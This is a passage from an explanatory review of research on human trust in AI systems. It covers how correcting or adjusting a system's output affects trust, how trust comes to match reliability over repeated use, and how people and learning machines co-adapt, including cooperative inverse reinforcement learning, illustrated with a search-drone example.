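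So some experience of adjusting the model made people more willing to stop adjusting it. This may have little to do with having a say. The participants who adjusted forecasts had seen the error that resulted, and a large error despite their attempt to improve on the model could teach them the limits of their own judgement. The others had made no forecasts of their own. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the difference.

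The basic result has held up with another task. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict how many bikes customers would hire in a given hour. When participants could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% when they couldn't. The researchers also showed some participants charts of how the model took account of factors such as the weather and time of day. Of those who saw the charts, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, which was not a significant difference.

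In Bohlen and colleagues' study, 68 of the 280 participants made more accurate predictions than the model, and all but one of the 68 had access to the model's predictions. A minority of people can evidently improve on a model's output.

An adjustment of this kind isn't a correction in the sense used so far, because the model stays the same and receives no feedback that it was wrong. It resembles flying the drone by hand over the flats after accepting the rest of its plan. The participants also didn't know the right answer when they made each adjustment, so they had no particular mistakes to focus on.

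### Correcting mistakes one can see

In the 2020 experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, the mistakes were obvious. The researchers told 153 people that an AI system had drawn boxes around the human faces in a set of photographs, but they had prepared the boxes by hand to control the errors. Each person reviewed three rounds of 30 images, and 18 of the 90 were wrong, with either a face missed or a box around something else. Some participants saw the system improve from 70% correct in the first round to 90% in the third. Others saw it decline from 90% to 70%, or stay at 80% throughout.

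All participants said whether each image was right or wrong. About half also had to fix the mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the system would update itself from their corrections between rounds, and told the rest that their answers would go to the researchers after the final round.

After each round, participants estimated the system's accuracy. At the end, they rated their agreement with three statements about trust, such as "The system performs reliably." Participants who drew corrections estimated lower accuracy and gave lower trust ratings (*p* < 0.01 for each). Both effects were modest, with drawing corrections accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings.

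The effect did not depend on whether the system improved, although the researchers had expected it to, based on the studies of human teams. Participants noticed the improvement. Among those who drew corrections, the ones who saw accuracy rise were more confident that the system was using their input than the ones who saw it stay the same, but they did not trust the system significantly more.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggested that corrections made the mistakes easier to remember. A participant could confirm a correct image and move on, but a mistake took time and some drawing. Suppose that, as a result, a person remembers each mistake as though it had happened *w* times. If the system's true accuracy is *a*, its accuracy will seem to be

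*a* / (*a* + *w*(1 − *a*)).

With *w* = 1.5, a system that is right 80% of the time will seem right about 73% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time will seem right about 93% of the time. On this account, corrections should do less damage to trust in a system that rarely needs them. The formula is only an illustration, since the researchers didn't test what people remembered.

The group that drew corrections differed from the other group in several ways, so other explanations are possible. They did more work, which may have annoyed them. They also had to wait 45 seconds between rounds while the system supposedly updated itself. Someone who waits for an update and then sees the same sorts of mistake again has reason to be disappointed, even if her memory is perfect.

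### Does it help to think that the system is learning?

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, tried to separate the effect of drawing corrections from the effect of expecting an update. They used the same face-detection task but kept the system's accuracy at 80% in every round. Some of the 107 participants only marked each image right or wrong, while the others also drew corrections. In both groups, the researchers told some people that the system would update itself between rounds and the rest that their answers were for quality control.

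Telling people about updates made no detectable difference to perceived accuracy or trust. This was a fairly weak test of whether *believing* in updates matters, because the people who were told about them were only mildly convinced. Their average agreement that the system correctly used their feedback was 4.71 on a seven-point scale (midpoint 4).

The abstract's claim about drawing corrections is stronger than the new results support. According to the abstract, corrections lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when there was an objectively correct answer. In the new experiment, drawing corrections had no significant effect on trust, and its effect on perceived accuracy narrowly missed the usual significance threshold, with a reported *p* of 0.050. (The test statistic in the paper, *F*(1, 103) = 3.71, corresponds to about 0.057.) The only significant effect was on perceived change. People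 who drew corrections were more inclined to think the system had got worse, though that result only just passed the threshold.

The 2020 experiment had found the reverse pattern, with significant effects on trust and perceived accuracy but none on perceived change. The abstract's claim therefore rests on that older experiment, the only one in which the system's accuracy changed.

The two experiments also overlap, because the new one reused data from 2020 for two of its four groups, the people who drew corrections and expected updates and the people who did neither. The data therefore can't show whether drawing corrections lowers trust only among people who expect an update, or whether the 2020 participants simply differed from the later ones. An experiment of this size could easily miss a small effect, so the new results don't overturn the old finding, but they don't clearly replicate it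 either.

### Objective and subjective corrections

Honeycutt and colleagues ran two further experiments with text. A simple classifier sorted textbook passages into history or computer science and showed the five words that had most influenced each decision. Participants reviewed three rounds of 15 passages, and the classifier sorted 80% of them correctly in every round. One group gave no feedback, a second corrected the classifier's choice of subject, and a third corrected both the subject and the list of five words. The researchers told both feedback groups that the system was updating itself, which again was untrue.

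Feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy in either of these experiments, the first with 144 online participants and the second with 94 university students. Perceived accuracy did change over time, however. It fell between the first and third rounds of the face-detection experiment and rose in the experiment with textbook passages. The systems' true accuracy stayed the same throughout, so participants' estimates must have been wrong in at least one round.

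Honeycutt and colleagues proposed that the difference between faces and text depends on whether a correction is objective or subjective. A face is either in the photograph or not, so a person who redraws a box is fixing an obvious error. But people can reasonably disagree about which five words best reveal that a passage is about history, so someone who edits the list may feel that she is bringing the system closer to her own way of thinking, and this may protect her trust in it. The researchers thought this could also explain why people welcomed control in other studies, including the one by Dietvorst and colleagues.

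The evidence for this explanation is weak. Perceived accuracy rose even among people who gave the text classifier no feedback, so the rise can't have come from making subjective corrections. Everyone saw the five words, and Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people may have gradually come to accept the system's reasoning, which would make the rise an effect of explanations.

Some of the rise may also have come from the order of the passages, which was the same for all the online participants. When the researchers varied the order for the students, round explained about 5% of the variation in perceived accuracy, down from about 17%, though the students may also have differed from the online participants in other ways. The researchers didn't report a similar check on the order of the photographs, so the fall in the face-detection task could have a similar cause.

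Correcting a passage's subject label is also objective, since every passage came from one of two kinds of textbook. If objective corrections lower trust, the people who made them should have trusted the classifier less than those who gave no feedback, but they didn't. The memory explanation fits this result a little better, because changing a label takes less effort than drawing a box and may be less memorable.

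The experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues don't fit the explanation well either. A student's rank on a maths test is a matter of fact, yet people were happier with a model that forecast it when they could adjust the forecasts. Unlike the people correcting face boxes, they couldn't see which outputs were wrong. So whether people can see the mistakes could matter as much as whether the right answer is a matter of opinion.

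Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity directly, and that the text system gave more explanation than the face detector did. The tasks also differed in the number of items and in what the comparison group did. None of the systems learned from its users. If they had, the researchers could not have separated the effect of giving feedback from that of using a better system. As a result, though, the experiments show how people react to a promise of learning, whereas in a system that really learns, a useful correction might prevent the next mistake.

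### Explanations and the chance to respond

A better comparison would test objective and subjective corrections in the same task. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) came close to this. Participants imagined that they had to sort their boss's emails by whether they were about hockey or baseball, and reviewed a model that might help them. Some could only look at the model's decisions, some confirmed or corrected its label for each email, and some gave it three important words for each email. For half of each group, the interface also highlighted the three words that had most influenced the model, as an explanation.

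In the first experiment, the researchers used a weak model that got 15 of the 20 emails right, and analysed responses from 178 people. Correcting labels and choosing important words both raised trust and reduced frustration compared with giving no feedback. Honeycutt and colleagues' account implies that correcting labels should have lowered trust, because it is about as objective as feedback can be. Choosing important words is more subjective, and the people who did it rated the model as *less* accurate than those who gave no feedback. The objective-subjective explanation doesn't predict either of these results.

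The memory explanation doesn't easily account for the lower accuracy ratings either. Participants chose three words for every email, whether the model had been right or wrong, so the extra work didn't draw particular attention to its mistakes. Choosing words may have made them notice how different their own approach was from the model's. Seventy-seven percent of the words they chose were not among the three that had most influenced the model's output for that email.

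Explanations lowered trust in the weak model and made people more frustrated, apparently because they showed how poor its reasoning was. People reacted worst when they saw an explanation and couldn't give feedback. The study found no significant interaction between explanations and feedback, although the researchers had expected explanations to be especially frustrating when people couldn't respond. Feedback seems to have helped about as much whether or not people saw explanations.

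The results were different in a second experiment, with 180 people and a stronger model that got 18 of the 20 emails right. Neither explanations nor feedback had a consistent effect on trust, but people who had to supply important words without seeing the model's own trusted it less than people who gave no feedback and saw no explanations. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may not want to give detailed feedback if they can't see why the model needs it. The request may well have seemed odd, since each person had to supply 60 words to help a model that had made two mistakes.

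They recommend that designers offer explanations and feedback together. This makes sense for a model like the weak one, but the results with the stronger model support only the narrower advice not to demand detailed feedback without an explanation.

It is harder to say why feedback raised trust in the weak email model when drawing corrections had lowered trust in the face detector. Part of the reason may be that the two studies asked different questions. Honeycutt and colleagues asked how well their system performed. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked people whether they "would trust this model" to categorise their boss's emails, after telling those who had given feedback that the model would now take it into account. Those people could reasonably trust a model they expected to be better than the one they had just reviewed. That might also explain why the people who chose words trusted the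 model more but rated it less accurate.

The participants also never saw the model's next set of decisions, so they couldn't find out whether their feedback had worked. The people correcting the face detector went on to two more rounds. But disappointment can't be the whole explanation, because drawing corrections seemed to lower trust even when the face detector improved.

### Expecting improvement that isn't coming

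Many participants who reviewed emails expected the model to improve even if nobody had corrected it. With the weak model, 47% of those who had given no feedback expected it to do better on new emails, compared with 59% of those who had corrected labels and 76% of those who had supplied words. When shown an email that the model had earlier got wrong, 53% of the no-feedback group predicted that it would now get it right. One of them explained that "these programs get better as they function and learn algorithms."

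An operator who wrongly believes that a drone learns from corrections may trust next week's plan more than today's, even though the same instruction will produce the same plan.

Participants who gave feedback had more reason to be optimistic. After the experiments, Smith-Renner and colleagues added each person's feedback to the model and tested the result. The weak model's accuracy rose from 76.5% to an average of 83.6% with corrected labels and 86.2% with important words. The stronger model's accuracy rose from 94.4% to only 95.1% and 95.8%, respectively. Participants had expected similar improvement from both models, with average ratings of 5.2 for the weak one and 5.0 for the strong one on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no change.

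## Does trust come to match how reliable the system is?

The people who reviewed the email model had to guess how it would do next, but an operator who uses a drone every week can keep track of how often its plans are good. If eight in ten are good, her trust could come to match that rate. That depends on which results she sees and how much weight she gives each one.

### Measuring the match

The most direct measure is to ask people how likely the system is to be right next time and compare their answer with its actual accuracy. If an operator says 60% and the drone is right 80% of the time, the estimate is 20 points too low. Trust questionnaires are harder to score, because "somewhat agree" doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. People may answer both kinds of question similarly, though. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), participants rated their trust in each of 15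 predictions and estimated its accuracy, and the two correlated at 0.87.

Reliance needs a different measure. Suppose the drone draws 100 plans, 80 of them good, and the operator accepts 80. Her acceptance rate matches the drone's reliability, but if she picks the plans at random, she can expect to accept 16 of the 20 bad ones and reject 16 of the 80 good ones. Researchers therefore distinguish over-reliance, which is accepting wrong outputs (here, 80% of the bad plans), from under-reliance, which is rejecting right ones (20% of the good plans).

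Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance in this kind of detail. They point out that someone who accepts a correct answer may have recognised that it was correct, or may simply have had the same answer in mind already. Most of the studies dealt with this by having people answer first, then see the advice and answer again. Ten used a pair of measures that count only the cases where the person and the system disagree and one of them is right. With the outcomes listed in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), these are

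relative AI reliance = wrong answers changed to match correct advice ÷ all wrong answers that met correct advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right answers that met wrong advice.

Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both.

If the answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, describe the usual formula:

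weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Studies typically report that people move, on average, about 30% of the way toward the advice they receive. That average could come from someone who always moves 30% of the way, or from someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the rest of the time.

Trust can also match a system's reliability at a given moment by accident. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. In *CRiDiT* (2026), a test of software that tracks trust step by step, for example, one participant began with a trust score of 0.66 in a system that the software scored at 0.93. The gap then shrank to 0.07, but only because the system's score fell while the participant's trust stayed the same. Later the participant's trust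 rose to 0.88, although nothing about the system had improved.

### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offer a simple model of how trust changes from round to round. The operator starts with some evidence in the system's favour, *a*, and some against it, *b*. Each success adds *u* to the evidence in favour, and each failure adds *v* to the evidence against. After *S* successes and *F* failures, her trust is

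(*a* + *uS*) / (*a* + *b* + *uS* + *vF*).

(In statistical terms, this is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion.) Over many rounds, the evidence she started with matters less and less. If the system is right a fraction *r* of the time, her trust tends to

*ru* / (*ru* + (1 − *r*)*v*).

For a system that is right 80% of the time, weighting successes and failures equally gives 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 0.80. If a failure counts three times as much as a success, the result is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.57. The table shows how two operators approach these values if both start with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, each success adds 1, and exactly 80% of rounds succeed.

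| Rounds | Trust if a failure counts the same as a success | Trust if a failure counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The second operator was closer to the truth before she had used the system. Further rounds don't remove her error, because every new failure also counts triple. The same formula described people who remember mistakes too well, so if correcting a mistake makes it more memorable, as Honeycutt and colleagues suggested, correction would raise *v*.

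Guo and Yang fitted their model to data from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while checking their images for threats. The drones' threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. Failures generally lowered trust more than successes raised it, though the factor of three above is only an example. The model used each person's first ten reports and then one report in every ten. Its typical error in predicting the rest was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. It didn't work well for some people whose trust swung widely, or for four who almost always reported very low trust.

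A trust score of 0.57 is an error only if the scale is meant to measure expected accuracy. An operator might know that the drone is right 80% of the time and still report middling trust because its failures are dangerous. That attitude is reasonable, but the danger shouldn't also lower her estimate of the drone's accuracy. She can account for the danger when she decides whether to rely on the drone, by requiring a higher chance of success. If she has already lowered her estimate, she counts the danger twice.

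The model also assumes that the system's reliability stays the same. Suppose it falls from 80% to 50% after 100 rounds. Twenty rounds later, the operator who weights failures and successes equally still has a trust of 0.75, because the old successes outnumber the new failures.

### Stopping too soon

An operator who stops using a system may also stop learning about it. Suppose each of the two operators in the table gives up on the drone as soon as her trust falls below 0.5, and sees no more of its results. The operator with equal weights gives up only if failures get two ahead of successes. The chance of this ever happening is 1 in 16.

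A failure on the first flight lowers the trust of the operator who counts failures triple to 0.33, and she stops using the drone for good. Even if the first flight goes well, a later cluster of failures can make her quit. She has about a 69% chance of quitting at some point, although her trust would settle above 0.5 if she continued.

Too little trust is harder to correct than too much, because an operator who doesn't trust a system enough to use it gets no evidence of its reliability unless she can see what it would have done. An operator who trusts it too much keeps using it, and will get evidence of its failures if she checks the results. The rescue team could have the drone draw a plan even when they intend to search on foot, and later compare the plan with where they found the walker.

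### Beliefs that stay put

Even people who see every result may be slow to learn from them. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI assistant for three tasks. It was right 30% of the time when detecting grammar errors, 60% when planning a day trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and in each round participants chose whether to use the assistant or answer for themselves. Either way, they saw both the assistant's answer and the correct one, so they could keep learning about the assistant even after they stopped using it. They then estimated how likely it was to be right in the next round.

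The researchers compared these estimates with what Bayes' rule would predict. They had asked each person in advance how much a single success or failure would change their initial belief, to work out how firmly they held it. On average, people revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as the rule predicted.

Revising beliefs too little mainly slows learning, unlike giving failures too much weight. An operator whose initial belief carries as much weight as ten rounds of evidence would halve her error in ten rounds if she updated correctly. If each revision were half the proper size, she would need about 30 rounds, but she would still get closer to the truth.

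In August 2026, the same researchers published a second analysis of the data, *The Belief Update Gate*. It found that people left their estimates unchanged in 67.3% of rounds. When they did change an estimate, the revisions were about 95% of the size that Bayes' rule predicted, compared with 49% across all rounds. So the 49% average mostly combines many unchanged estimates with a smaller number of roughly appropriate revisions.

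The researchers selected those rounds because the estimates had moved, which leaves out the weakest responses, so the finding doesn't prove that people learn almost perfectly when they learn at all. People may also have learned something in rounds where their estimate stayed the same. A person whose belief goes from 70% to 72% may leave the slider where it is, and someone on the thirtieth round may just be tired of moving it. People were more likely to change their estimate when the result was further from what they had expected, which is consistent with either explanation.

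Participants who never changed an estimate were off by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end of a task. Among the others, the average error fell from 30.5 to 21.1 points over ten rounds, a drop of only about a third. This comparison can't show whether the first group failed to learn, because an unchanged estimate has the same error even if the person's belief has changed.

### A few confident mistakes

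Some failures damage trust more than others. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), using a 60-round betting game. In each round, participants saw a question, an answer from a simulated AI system, and the system's stated confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned the result. The researchers invented the questions so that nobody could know or look up the answers.

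Normally, the system was right 70% of the time and its confidence was a useful guide, at 45% to 85% for right answers and 20% to 55% for wrong ones. Starting in round 11, it gave some participants several wrong answers in a row with 70% to 100% confidence. The table shows how people did afterwards.

| Confident mistakes | Average bet, last 20 rounds | Correct decisions, last 20 rounds | Total winnings from round 19 |
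|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

A single confident mistake had no statistically significant effect on bets, but five had an effect that lasted until the end of the game. By then, those five made up only a twelfth of the answers people had seen, so if people had simply tallied right and wrong answers, their bets would have recovered most of the way. Confident mistakes also did somewhat more harm than right answers given with low confidence. In the main experiment, people won about 4.0 cents a round after seeing five confident wrong answers and 4.2 cents after seeing five right answers given with low confidence. People who saw neither won about 5.2 cents a round over the same rounds.

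People could bet either that the system's answer was right or that it was wrong, so the bets don't purely measure trust in the system. A small bet shows that someone doubts their own ability to tell which answers are right. In the last 20 rounds, people who had seen five confident mistakes made correct decisions almost as often as those who had seen none, but they bet 1.5 cents less. They seem to have relearned how to interpret the system's confidence but remained less sure of their own judgment.

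*Interacting with fallible AI* reports a similar split. After a run of errors ended, people and the AI system together performed as well as they had before it, and people said they relied on the system as much, but their reported trust didn't recover. Neither result is much evidence of how long such effects last in ordinary use. The betting game took less than seven minutes on average, and people's feelings about a system may change in the days after a run of errors.

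### Trust in different kinds of task

Trust that matches a system's overall accuracy can still be wrong for every task it does, as with the drone that finds people on open ground but misses them under trees. In another version of the betting game, each question was labelled as trivia or mathematics, and the system made confident mistakes in only one of the two subjects. Bets fell by an estimated 0.94 cents in that subject and 0.53 cents in the other. People did form separate levels of trust for the two subjects, but mistakes in one also lowered their trust in the other, by more than half as much.

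Beliefs also carried over between tasks in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. People who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. The researchers treat any carry-over as a departure from rational updating, which seems too strict. If an assistant plans trips well, that is some reason to expect it to do other things well, at least until there is direct evidence. But people who update slowly may keep the carried-over belief for too long.

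In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people pay particular attention to failures on easy tasks, as they might if failing at something simple makes a system seem unpredictable. Each of 577 people in the United States watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five. The failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for chances to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Under the auction's rules, their best strategy was to bid what they thought a chance was worth.

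The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, but the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that people may care less about whether errors are surprising than about whether the pattern of errors is clear, and both patterns were about equally easy to spot.

The bids depended only weakly on the number of errors. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants had to write their own prompts, so they may reasonably have expected a lower success rate. But if this lowered everyone's chances by the same proportion, the highest bid should still have been 1.8 times the lowest, and it was only 1.3 times. Participants saw a summary of the tool's results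 before bidding, so they can't simply have lost count.

### Results that come late or never

In all these experiments, participants learned whether the system had been right. Outside a laboratory, an operator may never find out. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test what difference this makes, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered difficult two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

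When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned which assistant to trust. Reliance generally started high and fell when people saw evidence of mistakes, so feedback helped mainly by reducing undeserved trust.

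The researchers chose questions that people found hard to judge for themselves. In a preliminary test, students got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing. The result therefore applies best when people can't easily judge an answer, which is also when they have most reason to ask for help. Someone who asks for a summary of a report she knows well, by contrast, can notice errors without being told about them.

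An older study, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), found a similar dependence on feedback. People who learned the outcomes relied on the AI more over time, but relied on it less after it had been wrong. Those who didn't learn the outcomes showed neither trend.

When a result arrives late, people may also blame the wrong thing. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) analysed how 26 people played six rounds of a naval battle game. In each round, players divided five aircraft between defence and attack once a minute for up to seven minutes, with a separate AI system advising on each. The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players tended to score highest when they waited for the enemy and then sent out defenders gradually. But after a bad round, players who kept the same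 overall strategy often switched from attacking early to attacking late, although the timing of the attack mattered less.

Parakh and Feigh conclude that the delay in feedback led players to blame the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser. The experiment supports only part of this, because it had no comparison group with immediate feedback and so can't show that the delay was responsible. The researchers also inferred blame from the players' moves. They asked players after every game how much they trusted each adviser, but didn't analyse the answers.

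Misplaced blame could distort trust. Suppose one program plans a drone's route and is right 95% of the time, while another looks for people in the images and is right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent and a search succeeds only when both are right, 71% of searches will succeed. An operator who sees only the final result, and gives both programs equal credit or blame for it, will come to trust each as if it were right 71% of the time. That is nearly right for the image program but 24 points too low for the planner, and the operator will keep trusting both equally however many more searches they see.

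### When repetition works

Repetition can calibrate trust when the operator sees the results of each kind of task, can tell which part of the system produced them, and gives successes and failures their proper weight. She also has to keep seeing results after her trust falls, and the system has to stay much the same while she learns. The evidence is strongest for visible results, because Jones and colleagues compared people who had them with people who didn't. In principle, operators also need to blame the right part of the system for a failure, but the naval game is weak evidence of how often people fail to do so.

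Even under these conditions, an operator can need many rounds to calibrate her trust. A system that is right 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of getting its first ten answers all right, and a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right. Very reliable systems are even harder to tell apart. A system that is right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of getting 20 rounds right in a row, compared with 36% for one that is right 95% of the time. If the operator thought the two equally likely beforehand, 20 perfect rounds should make her only about 70% confident that she has the better one, even though the other fails five times as often. She also needs separate evidence for each kind of task.

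The drone operator could therefore learn how reliably the drone plans a search but still misjudge how reliably it finds people. She sees within seconds whether a plan covers the area she meant, and she can test as many plans as she likes. But when the drone flies over a wood and reports nobody there, she usually can't tell whether the wood was empty or the drone missed someone. If she counts every such flight as a success, her trust in its searches will rise even when it misses someone.

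## What happens when the machine is also learning from the operator?

Suppose a machine multiplies the operator's input by an internal setting called the gain. The operator wants an output of 10. She enters 5, the gain is 1, and the output is 5. She needs twice as much, so she doubles her input to 10. But the machine also responds to the error by doubling its gain to 2, so the output is 20. She then halves her input and the machine halves its gain, which brings the output back to 5. If they keep correcting in the same way, the output will alternate between 20 and 5 forever.

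Each correction would have been right if the other side had not adapted. If only the operator or only the machine adapts, the next output is 10. It is also 10 if both adapt but each makes only half of the correction, multiplying by √2 (about 1.41), because √2 × √2 = 2.

The same thing could happen with a drone that learns. If its strips are half as wide as the operator wants, she may get into the habit of entering double the distance. If the software has meanwhile learned from her complaints to double every distance, her next strip will be twice as wide as she wants.

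### How much each side should correct

Let *e* be the logarithm of the target divided by the output, so that *e* is zero when the output is right. If the operator makes up a fraction *a* of this error in each round and the machine makes up a fraction *b*, the error in the next round is

(1 − *a* − *b*)*e*.

In the first example *a* and *b* were both 1, so the error changed sign each time and never shrank. With *a* = *b* = 0.9, the output overshoots, going from 5 to 17.4 and then 6.4, but gradually settles at 10. If *a* + *b* is more than 2, the swings grow. Because the sum determines whether the output settles, an operator can't tell whether her own corrections are too large unless she knows how strongly the machine is reacting.

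Much of the research on this question concerns brain–computer interfaces, which let people move a cursor or a robotic arm with their brain activity. The user learns to produce clearer signals, while the decoder, the software that turns those signals into movements, can adapt to the user. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, a review of this work, notes that in models the combined system can become unstable if the user and decoder learn at badly matched rates. It also reports that completely retraining the decoder every day disrupts the user's learning, but that people whose decoders occasionally adapt show signs of skill similar to those of people with fixed decoders.

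Machine adaptation can still be useful. *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* (De Santis, 2021) modelled users who learned at different speeds and found that an adaptive interface helped all of them reach a stable solution sooner than a static one did. The user and interface settled fastest when both adapted at the same rate.

Another remedy is for the operator and the machine to take turns adapting. *Brain computer interface learning for systems based on electrocorticography* describes a procedure in which the decoder stayed constant for about 15 minutes while the user practised. The user then tried to behave consistently for another 15 minutes, which gave the researchers steady data for recalibrating the decoder. In the example with the gain, only one side would correct in any round.

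*Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) showed that, under the assumptions of its model, joint adaptation can't outperform the best possible fixed decoder with a user who learns to use it optimally. This makes sense because the designer could have started with any good decoder that the two sides end up with. In practice, though, the designer may not know which decoder will suit a particular person.

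### Whose change worked?

Even if the output reaches 10, the operator may learn the wrong lesson. Suppose she and the machine each contribute a factor of √2, so she raises her input by 41% and sees the output double. If she believes the machine is static, she will conclude that a 41% increase in input doubles the output. When she later needs 20, she will raise her input by 41% again. If the machine has stopped adapting by then, she will get only 14.1.

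She knows how much she changed her own input, but to work out the machine's share by division, she would also need to know that the output is the input times a gain, which is the rule she is trying to learn. She could enter 5 again to find out whether the machine has changed. An output of 7.1 would show that it had, because the same input used to give 5.

The result of this test is harder to interpret with the learning drone. If she types "search near the river" again and gets a wider strip, she knows that the software has changed, but not which of her corrections changed it or whether it will change again tomorrow.

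The machine has the same difficulty in reverse. If the operator accepts a plan after a software change, the software may have improved, or she may have learned to phrase her request to suit the old version. Taking turns to change helps with both problems, because any difference in the result must then come from the side that changed or from chance. Designers can also have the machine explain what it hasn't learned, or let people edit its rules by hand.

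### A goal that only the operator knows

So far the machine has had a known target, but usually it has to infer what the operator wants as well as work out how to provide it. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell proposed a version called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the problem as a game played by a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these as it observes what the person does.

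Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person has a reason to choose actions that show the robot what she wants. Even if she would do the job differently alone, she may do better to start with a step that makes her goal obvious, so that the robot can help with the rest. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models the person as pedagogic in this sense and the robot as pragmatic, meaning that it expects her to choose her actions this way and interprets them accordingly.

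In their example, a person in a simulated kitchen wants soup, but the robot initially predicts that she wants salad. Salad needs spinach and soup doesn't. On her second turn, she waits instead of adding an ingredient. Suppose the robot had put the probability of salad at 80%. A literal robot assumes that she acts as though it already knew her goal. Under that assumption, she might wait whichever dish she wanted, so the robot learns almost nothing from her waiting. A pragmatic robot expects someone who wanted salad to add spinach to make this clear. If she would wait 10% of the time when she wanted salad and 80% when she wanted soup, Bayes' rule raises the probability of soup from 20% to 67%.

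(These percentages are invented, but the simulation worked in the same way. The person took the same actions with both robots, and only the pragmatic one made soup.)

In the mathematical version, the person chooses an action with a probability proportional to *e*^(*βQ*). *Q* is how well the pair can expect to do after that action, given what the robot will believe after seeing it, and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the best option. The robot uses the same formula to interpret what she does. How she chooses and how the robot interprets her choices depend on each other, so the solution is a pair of strategies that are consistent with each other.

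Fisac and colleagues calculated how often the pair would cook the right meal when there were four possible recipes.

| How reliably the person chooses | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| *β* = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| *β* = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| *β* = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always picks the best action | 71% | 100% |

These figures show how well the method works if people behave as it assumes. Each robot was paired with a simulated person who behaved as its model assumed, so the literal robot's partner made no attempt to teach. The table doesn't show what would happen if a pragmatic robot were paired with someone who was only cooking. If she waited because she was tired, the robot might mistake the pause for a message.

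The approach also assumes that the person can tell roughly what the robot has learned so far, because otherwise she won't know what it still needs to learn. An operator with a poor mental model of a learning system may therefore teach it badly.

Even two cooperative players may fail to settle on the same code. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person with a red and a blue button and a robot that can fetch a red or a blue object. The natural convention is to press red for the red object, but pressing red for the blue one would work equally well if both used that convention. If they start with different conventions and both switch after the first mistake, they will still disagree, much as the operator and the machine did when both doubled.

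A robot can also teach its operator. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* models people who start with an inaccurate idea of what a robot can do and partly adapt to the robot as they learn more. The robot can use this model to decide when an action is worth taking for what it shows people about the robot's abilities.

### Measuring agreement in both directions

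Agreement between a person and a machine can mean several things. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, distinguish the true task from each side's model of itself and each side's model of the other. A robot can have an accurate model of what a person wants while the person has no idea what the robot is trying to do. The two can also understand each other perfectly and both be wrong about the task.

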